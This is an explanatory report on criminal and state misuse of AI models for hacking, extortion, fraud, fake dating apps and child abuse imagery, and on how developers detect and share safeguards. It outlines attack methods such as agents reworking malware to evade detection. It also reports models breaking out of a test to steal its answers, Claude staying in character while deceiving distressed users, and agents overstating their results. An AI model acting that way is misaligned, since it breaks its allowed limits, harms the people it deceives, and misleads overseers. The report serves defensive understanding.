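# AI misuse for crime and weapons development, and how frontier developers share safeguards against it

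## What AI misuse is, and what a developer can see and do

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. People have used general-purpose models, which others use for office work and programming, to break into company networks, run fake dating apps, profile dissidents and write guidance software for rockets. These cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped on its model, Claude, between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the report is weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are frontier developers, meaning companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability. They now look for misuse of their own products, close the accounts behind it and share some of what they learn.

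The definition of misuse depends on a person's intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks) from malfunctions. A July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, belongs with the malfunctions. OpenAI (2026) found that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get the test's answers, which nobody had asked them to do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack much like one a criminal might have launched with an AI agent, but there was no malicious user to ban.

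### Terms

Investigators want to know a model's uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with it than with the other tools available. A swindler who used to write twenty letters a day by hand and now sends two thousand has gained a lot, while one who asks a model for facts that any search engine would return has gained almost nothing. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Uplift is hard to measure because investigators can't observe the same criminal doing the same job without the model, and because more output doesn't necessarily mean more harm. For example, one operator in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public comments. Anthropic judged that the model mainly added volume and the appearance of authenticity, and that the campaign reached no real people.

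Many requests are also hard to judge because they are dual use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful applications. A hospital technician may ask for a program that checks the hospital's computers for missing security updates, and an extortionist may ask for the same program in the same words. The text often does not show who is asking or why. Anthropic's investigators add that in biology, people who openly state a wish to do harm are often less sophisticated, since capable actors know that the developer is watching and present their work as ordinary research.

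A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Examples include training a model to refuse to write a ransom note and closing the account of the person who asked for one. Much detection depends on classifiers, which are programs that score text or model activity for signs of a given kind of misuse.

Threat intelligence is what investigators learn about who is attacking or misusing systems, by what methods and against whom. For example, a developer might work out that one gang opens its accounts from a particular network address and targets hotel booking sites. The address is an indicator, a technical trace that others can search for in their own records.

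Some of this information is an information hazard, meaning that spreading it creates a risk even though it is true. When Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research on its platform, it did not name the institutions, the countries or the specific agents or techniques involved, partly to protect the scientists, whom it did not accuse of meaning harm. As a result, outsiders cannot easily check whether the company judged the cases correctly.

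### How people reach a model

What a developer can see and control depends heavily on the route by which a person reaches the model.

A developer usually sees the most when someone uses its chatbot app in a browser. The user has an account, so the developer can link conversations to sign-up details, any payment and the network address. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that the company keeps both sides of conversations on its consumer plans. OpenAI says its automated systems monitor for serious misuse, and that human reviewers sometimes examine the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life. The developer can block an answer or close the account. It knows less about who the user is, because an account may require little more than an email address. One Iranian operation that Anthropic stopped had spread its work over free accounts in 16 separate one-person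 organisations.

A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. The customer proves its identity with a key, a secret string of characters, and the developer bills the key's owner. The developer therefore knows its customer, but the text sent to the model may come from the customer's own customers, whom the developer has never dealt with.

Business customers can often get a further protection, zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff cannot review this content, apart from images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Automated checks still run, but they assess each interaction individually, so they may miss an espionage or extortion campaign made up of hundreds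 of requests that each look harmless.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' first responses to this gap. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for use of its most capable models. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that automatically looks for patterns across related requests and shows its staff only the type and severity of the suspected misuse. Anthropic then moved partway toward OpenAI's approach. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes an arrangement designed with more than 100 business customers. The logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and warnings go to the customer's security staff. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers may use several of the newest models with zero retention, although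 Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that live classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic.

Sending warnings to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen an honest bank's key. It would help far less if the customer were the wrongdoer, so much depends on how carefully the developer decides who is eligible.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, so the evidence of misuse may sit with the reseller. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon's Bedrock service keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models, and all traffic from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, with exceptions for eligible customers. Amazon does not share that content with either developer. Its own staff may review flagged Fable traffic, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the rules. For some other models, including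 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon retains nothing. If a group divided its work between Anthropic's interface and Amazon's, neither company's investigators would have the whole record.

When a thief uses a customer's access key, the activity appears in the developer's records as that customer's. One politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his traffic with that of their owners. In the thefts Anthropic describes, the keys were taken from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's. Stolen keys also supply a black market in resold access, and one account Anthropic examined was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated buyers. The developer can watch for traffic that does not fit the customer's habits and cancel the key, but this also interrupts whatever the rightful owner had built on it. Anthropic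 points out that this kind of theft is difficult to detect without some monitoring of traffic.

**Downloaded weights.** An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer who offers a model through a programming interface can check customers, monitor for misuse and enforce its policies. The developer can't do any of this centrally for downloaded copies or reliably recall them, and users can switch off any filters that came with the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with sexual abuse images, notes that developers often collect contact details and require users to accept terms before a download. These steps record who downloaded the model but don't constrain what they do with it. A hidden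 mark in the model's output may help to trace images that circulate, if it survives later alteration of the model, but it gives the developer no information about images that someone makes and keeps private.

### One case from start to finish

The case below is invented, though its steps resemble those in the developers' published accounts.

A man opens an API account in the name of a small security consultancy. He first asks the model for a program that sorts a list of leaked staff logins by employer. A classifier gives the request a medium score, and the model helps him because consultants do this sort of work for clients. Over the next four days, he has the model summarise files from a chain of dental clinics, including patient records, and then asks for a letter telling the owners how much to pay to keep those records private. The model refuses. That request, added to the earlier scores,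 puts the account over the threshold for review, and the system sends it to a human investigator.

The investigator reads the flagged exchanges together. She finds no sign that the clinics hired this man, and she finds a second account with the same payment card, already being used against an accountancy firm. She closes both accounts. Her colleagues use the exchanges to adjust the classifier so that it will flag a similar run of requests sooner.

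So far the man has lost access to one company's model. The developer sends the network addresses and the pattern in his account names to its competitors, either directly or through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, it has run a sharing agreement among its members since March 2025. The developer leaves the patient records out of the message because the competitors have no use for them. One competitor searches its logs and finds that the man used its model to finish his letter.

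The next step is referral, in which the developer tells the clinics that someone has been inside their network and gives the police what it knows about him. Some months later, it publishes an account of what the man attempted and how far he got, but leaves out the victim's name and the wording of the requests that worked.

Real cases roughly follow this course. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The company banned the accounts, began building a classifier to detect such activity, gave technical indicators to partners and published the case. Sometimes a competitor's warning comes first. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement. Banned operators may also return. In May 2026 Anthropic closed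 the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

### Why developers do this work, and where it stops

The main argument for involving developers is that they can sometimes see misuse earlier than others can. A developer may see someone planning a propaganda campaign that a social network would usually find only once the posts were circulating. It may also come across weapons software while engineers are still writing it, whereas governments and United Nations panels have traditionally pieced together weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. If only the developer has a record of the activity, nobody else can act on it until the developer does something.

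A developer still sees only part of what happens. Anthropic writes of influence operations that "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live", and it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happens afterwards. Sometimes it learns the outcome by luck. When a group in Yemen came back within hours of a rocket test to ask Claude what had gone wrong, Anthropic concluded that the test had probably failed. In the invented case, the developer might never find out whether the clinics paid.

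A developer can enforce its terms of use, but it cannot search a house, compel a bank to hand over records or arrest anyone. A mistaken ban can cut off a legitimate researcher, which is one reason to have a person review difficult cases.

Developers are also competing businesses. The dispute over data retention was partly about safety and partly about what large customers would agree to buy. Anthropic's list of misuse includes illicit distillation, in which rival laboratories covertly train their models on Claude's outputs to acquire similar abilities. Anthropic argues that the resulting models lack Claude's safeguards and can learn dangerous skills. Distillation also gives competitors abilities that Anthropic paid to develop, at a fraction of the cost.

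## How AI is used to break into computer systems and extort their owners

A break-in usually takes several steps. An attacker looks for a weak point, gets in through a software flaw or with a stolen password, moves from the first machine to others and copies valuable data. Extortionists then demand money in exchange for not publishing it. Attackers at first used AI models mainly for help with single steps, such as writing a script or interpreting an error message. Some now hand over several steps in a row to an agent, a program in which a model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next.

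### From adviser to operator

In one case that Anthropic published in August 2025, a Chinese hacker consulted Claude for nine months while attacking telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems in Vietnam. Claude wrote scanning tools and helped plan the next moves, but the hacker carried them out. In another, a British criminal used Claude to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it in packages costing $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have programmed the encryption alone.

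The operator of an extortion campaign that may have reached at least 17 organisations used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operator gave Claude Code written instructions on preferred methods, and it searched for vulnerable systems, worked inside the victims' networks and helped to choose which files to take. It also read stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

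A month later Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had built a framework that divided an attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude at once.

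Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pattern and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than a person could type. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. To steal a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

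The estimate measures the amount of work, but people made the important decisions. They chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

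By September 2026, Anthropic had found actors of every type it investigated, from state services to individuals, working in the same way. Two of its cases show what AI agents contributed to espionage and extortion.

### A Russian espionage operation

Anthropic calls the espionage actor GTG-20006 and considers the evidence consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. One of the operators spoke Russian. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scouting and live operations, counting those it only studied as well as those it broke into. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies.

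The group used AI at every stage. AI agents set up the websites and servers for deceptive emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software (malware). When a product did, the agents kept altering and rebuilding the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group then used the new version.

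Defenders have long slowed attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that rebuilding tools automatically shifts the burden back onto defenders. It adds that a capable attacker could outpace them "at least in theory", but gives no measurements of how quickly either side moved in this case.

The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out the system's design and suppliers, and learned about a product the company had not announced. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology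 authority in North Africa.

The group also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to redirect guests' connections and try to infect their phones and laptops. It was especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, which gives some outside support to Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks.

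### One supplier and about 200 clients

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large databases and threatening to leak them unless the owner pays. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of accounts whose users it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The users in each cluster had their own tools but followed a similar routine. They gathered passwords and keys, checked which still worked, went straight to the customer databases and demanded money.

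One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that programmers had left inside. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic ties to the affiliate began with this search or a parallel one for programmers' credentials. The affiliate also carelessly exposed parts of the operation's own infrastructure.

Another affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet. Such a company holds data for all its clients, so one break-in can expose many organisations. The affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 clients and, in about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers. These tokens can let the holder into an account without a password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work.

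The affiliates also stole their victims' keys to AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and compromised a French retail chain. The stolen keys gave them computing power at someone else's expense, and they could also sell the keys.

The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The only evidence for some of their other successes is their own claims, such as that they could remotely control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

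### What people still did

In these cases, people selected the targets, reviewed what the agents brought back and decided how to profit from it. The Russian group's operators stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions behind their automated workflows. The ShinyHunters affiliates often set a general goal, such as retrieving data with a particular password, and left the agent to make sense of a system they did not understand themselves.

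A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, used AI agents to do some of its work unsupervised. Thirteen agents gathered public military and government material on a schedule. Others examined security products for flaws around the clock, and one workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. But members of the group took part directly when they broke into a network.

Anthropic warns against treating an AI agent's autonomy as a measure of harm. An unattended agent may only be collecting public web pages, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in the 2026 cases.

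### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A sample of this size can show more about what most attackers want from a model than a few remarkable cases can. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The study excluded banned accounts if the team did not have enough detail about their activity.

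The team summarized what each user had done, picked out the techniques in each summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations. Together, the accounts covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics, from first reconnaissance to final damage, but unevenly.

| What users sought the model's help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
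|---|---|
| Any form of evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware or other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help building tools and hiding them, while far fewer used the model to make decisions inside a network they had already entered.

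Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. A high score means that an account deserves attention, not that the attack will work.

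Lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network, was the clearest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, because helping someone inside a live network counts as both a larger contribution by the model and a sign of greater impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques (0.27). Scores did not differ detectably between people using the chat app, the programming interface or a coding agent.

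The Chinese state group GTG-1002 shows that counting techniques is not enough to judge risk. It used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the group's agents linked the steps together and chose what to do next. The ATT&CK catalogue had no category for this behaviour.

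The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The mix of techniques changed less. Observations of people looking up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while tool development fell by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. A modest rise in scores could have moved many accounts from low to medium risk, so the figures don't show that the danger nearly doubled.

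### Attacks that run on many models

Anthropic's records cover people who used Claude. In late 2026 police and security companies were more concerned with ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses and connects to whichever model the user chooses. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI found attackers' copies mostly ran Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have no record of what those models did.

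On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks (reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). The FBI said some intruders had gone from first targeting a system to gaining administrator-level control in under three hours. It also warned that ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many organisations at once. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the developer had withdrawn the tool in October and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then, copies were circulating freely.

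Investigators have published several figures on the damage, which iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* brings together:

- Microsoft attributed an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of backup services, to a China-aligned group that it calls Storm-0940. The group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that it had compromised.
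- CrowdStrike, another security company, found that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and had compromised at least nine.
- One attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records. The suspects had mostly used ARTEX.

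Investigators confirmed that attackers broke into about 7% of the targets in the ConnectWise attack and fewer than 5% in the CrowdStrike case. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed or unreported, but most attempts probably failed. Headlines that give only the number of targets make the attacks look more successful than they were. Even so, a low success rate can be enough for an attacker whose agents try hundreds of targets.

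An agent's own reports of success are also poor evidence. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and early November, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. The agents were looking for keys to commercial AI models, and their operators used the stolen keys to run further searches. Amazon could not verify the successes the agents reported elsewhere. Some of those reports may well have been false, since Claude often overstated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign.

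### Old methods, or a new kind of attack?

The sceptical reading is that AI makes familiar attacks faster. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities, and wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. OpenAI published this in October 2025, before Anthropic published its report on the Chinese state campaign, and has not clearly revised the judgement since. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, covered scams and influence operations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes an October 2026 report that covered influence operations.

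Google's assessment changed during 2026. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. It also reported that a criminal group had used AI to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one the software's maker did not yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered their use of the exploit.

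In September, Google described an attacker whose agents had planned, built and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. But Google had not yet seen "fully autonomous pipelines" used against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google published an announcement titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

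The evidence behind the November heading is narrower than its wording. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google had found a framework that could study a software weakness and exploit it without human involvement, and tied it to activity against French websites. Other agents could compare a program before and after a security update, identify the flaw it fixed and build an attack on anyone who had not installed the update. These tools can carry out whole stages of an attack, but they do not amount to a system that picks its own victims, breaks in and collects the money. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) notes Google's view that the tools are fast but, at least for now, leave traces that make them easier to spot.

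*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) covers a second FBI notice, from early December, which listed 102 network addresses for defenders to look for. Although the FBI describes a shift to largely automated attacks, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest claims about autonomy, agrees with the sceptics about techniques. None of the operations in its September 2026 report relied on a kind of attack that defenders had never seen, although some attackers found previously unknown flaws. The sceptical view holds up less well for labour than for techniques, because agents now do hours of work that attackers once had to do themselves or pay others to do. That change may matter more than a new technique would to a company that takes a week to install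 updates.

### Uplift and the skill gap

Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed is the easiest to see. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Scale is the number of victims an attacker can handle at once. Anthropic does not define depth closely, but it seems to mean how far attackers get into a victim's systems and how much they can do with what they find. The Russian group's analysis of the stolen drone software is a good example of depth.

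These accounts all describe what attackers achieved with AI, but they don't measure uplift, which is how much more the attackers achieved than they would have without it. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so its affiliates would probably have had some of their 2026 success without AI.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's broadest claim, that AI has given criminals and lone activists abilities that only states used to have, leaving intent as the main difference between them. The best example supporting it is a lone hacktivist who used stolen keys in the spring of 2026 to target 42 organisations connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and then built a search engine for finding people affiliated with a political movement by name. Anthropic believes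 such a campaign would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

But many of the people in these cases were not beginners. Two members of GTG-10007 were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The ransomware seller, who apparently could not program encryption, is better evidence that AI can make up for missing skill. AI has probably narrowed the gap between criminals and state services in labour and tools. The cases are weaker evidence that criminals now match state services in patience or discipline, and the French-speaking affiliate's exposed servers suggest that some do not.

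None of this shows how common AI-run attacks are. The 832 accounts are only those Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Researchers counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November, and a later count found 8,427, but some of the panels belong to security testers. The FBI's December notice gave no number of incidents. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, suggests in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now uses AI in some way, which may be right but is an assumption. Victims may never learn whether an agent took their files, even if they find the files online.

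## How AI is used for fraud, sexual abuse images and surveillance

Data thieves often supply fraudsters. Anthropic found that the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Buyers got the cardholders' personal details and could look up their addresses on an interactive map.

A fraudster who has such a record must still win the victim's trust and get the money out. AI can help with much of this, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

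### The stages of a fraud

Some malware copies browsing records and other data from a victim's computer. In 2025 Anthropic found a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who had Claude read data stolen this way, sort the websites each victim visited and build a profile of the person's interests. A fraudster could use the profile to decide whom to approach and what story to tell them. Anthropic did not link this activity to any completed fraud.

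Scammers can use AI to invent or impersonate someone the victim will trust. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI has warned of AI-made social media profiles, identity documents and cloned voices, and of fake videos that show public figures or the victim's relatives.

Fraudsters then use AI to converse with their victims, often in a language the fraudsters barely know. One Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped romance scammers write to people in the United States, Japan and Korea, and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". Anthropic points out that fluent messages lack the clumsy phrasing that used to put victims on their guard.

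AI also helps some criminals make money from what they steal. A Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only service that checked which stolen cards still worked and resold them. Anthropic's fraud cases do not cover money laundering, so AI's role in it remains unclear.

### The dating apps

A Chinese app studio automated conversation on a much larger scale. It ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in that time. The studio would have needed about 350 people to write that many, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day.

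Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Its software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. A weaker AI model suggested replies for them to send. The studio apparently still found it easier to hire people for live video than to imitate a face convincingly.

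Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play with a companion chatbot. The studio deceived its users through what it told them and how it charged them, neither of which appeared in the text Claude received. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Anthropic does not estimate how much the users spent. Most of them probably spent far less on coins in an app than they would have lost to an investment scam, so the number of people reached is a poor guide to the money lost.

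### The North Korean job fraud

The North Korean operatives in Anthropic's 2025 report posed as software developers from other countries and got remote jobs at technology companies. The FBI has estimated that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes.

The operatives used Claude to invent work histories and prepare for interviews, but they mostly used it to do their jobs once hired. Anthropic judged about 80% of their use to be consistent with active employment. The operatives asked for help with code, messages to colleagues and small cultural questions, such as what a smiley meant.

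Earlier workers had trained for years at elite North Korean universities, which probably limited how many the government could place. Anthropic argues that AI has removed this limit, because the newer operatives did not appear able to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. If they couldn't, their case is stronger evidence of uplift than the dating apps, because the model supplied skills they lacked. But Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from the operatives' requests, and people also ask models for things they could do themselves. The FBI's estimate covers the whole scheme, so it does not show how much AI added.

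### How much of the money AI accounts for

The FBI counted AI-related losses separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of more than $893 million. These complaints accounted for about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI received and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

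These figures show little sign that AI increased the amount each victim lost. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 complaints of online fraud overall, with losses of $17.7 billion, or roughly $39,000 per complaint. Complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $40,000.

Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That was about 7% of the $8.6 billion people lost to all investment scams. By comparison, the FBI's *IC3 brochure* lists $929 million in losses to romance and similar confidence scams, with or without AI.

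The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can mention AI only if they notice it, and most users of the dating apps probably did not. Some figures could also be too high, since a victim might mention AI only because a scammer promised profits from an AI trading program. The 4% is best read as the share of losses in which the victim had some reason to mention AI.

### Sexual abuse images

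Image models can produce a sexual picture of a child who does not exist. People also use them to turn an ordinary photograph of a real child into a sexual one, or to make new images from a record of past abuse. Extortionists use such pictures to threaten people. The two best-known sets of figures cover only children, and they measure different things.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts individual files that its analysts judge to be illegal. In 2025 they identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos, 14% more than in 2024, according to Jacques's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026). These were 4,586 still images and 3,443 videos. Of the videos, 65% were in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. In the first half of 2026, analysts found 6,310 illegal still images,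 according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Most of these images depicted girls.

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child, so the headline totals do not show how many children are depicted. The totals also do not separate invented children from real ones.

The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse files rose by 14% in 2025, while the number of reports containing them rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many files. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material of all kinds, so fewer than 0.2% involved realistic AI imagery.

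In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from the public and from technology companies, which must by law report abuse material they become aware of. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with any connection to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 1.5 million for 2025.

Most of that jump came from mistaken reports. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, and filed about 1.1 million reports. When its staff reviewed the matches, they found that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 were real abuse material. Amazon withdrew the mistaken reports, which is probably why NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives a total of more than 400,000.

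Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces much of the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a new AI-made image, a written request or an old photograph in its training data. Amazon said none of its reports involved AI-made material. But for months, press coverage and a press release for a Senate bill cited the early 2025 figures as evidence of a flood of AI-made images.

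NCMEC's revised count separates these meanings:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool or altering one, with no written prompt | 145,000+ |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000+ |
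| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 200,000+ |

The first three rows total about 182,000 reports, the best available figure for offenders' use of AI tools. Many of these reports concern attempts or uploads, so the total is not a count of finished images.

Companies also overlook AI-made files. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that sent in reports had marked only about 11,000.

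### Altered pictures of real children, and extortion

Some of the best evidence on fake sexual images of real children comes from the children themselves. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a helpline called Report Remove. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed that someone had faked at least some of the images, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports included illegal imagery, but they relied on the child's word that it was fake. The count also includes images faked with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

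NCMEC knows of more than 275 children directly victimised with AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Some offenders were classmates who used "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

Extortionists usually trick a child into sending a sexual image and then demand money or more images. With AI, they can make the threat without getting an image from the child. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a picture and the offender used AI to make an explicit one to use as blackmail.

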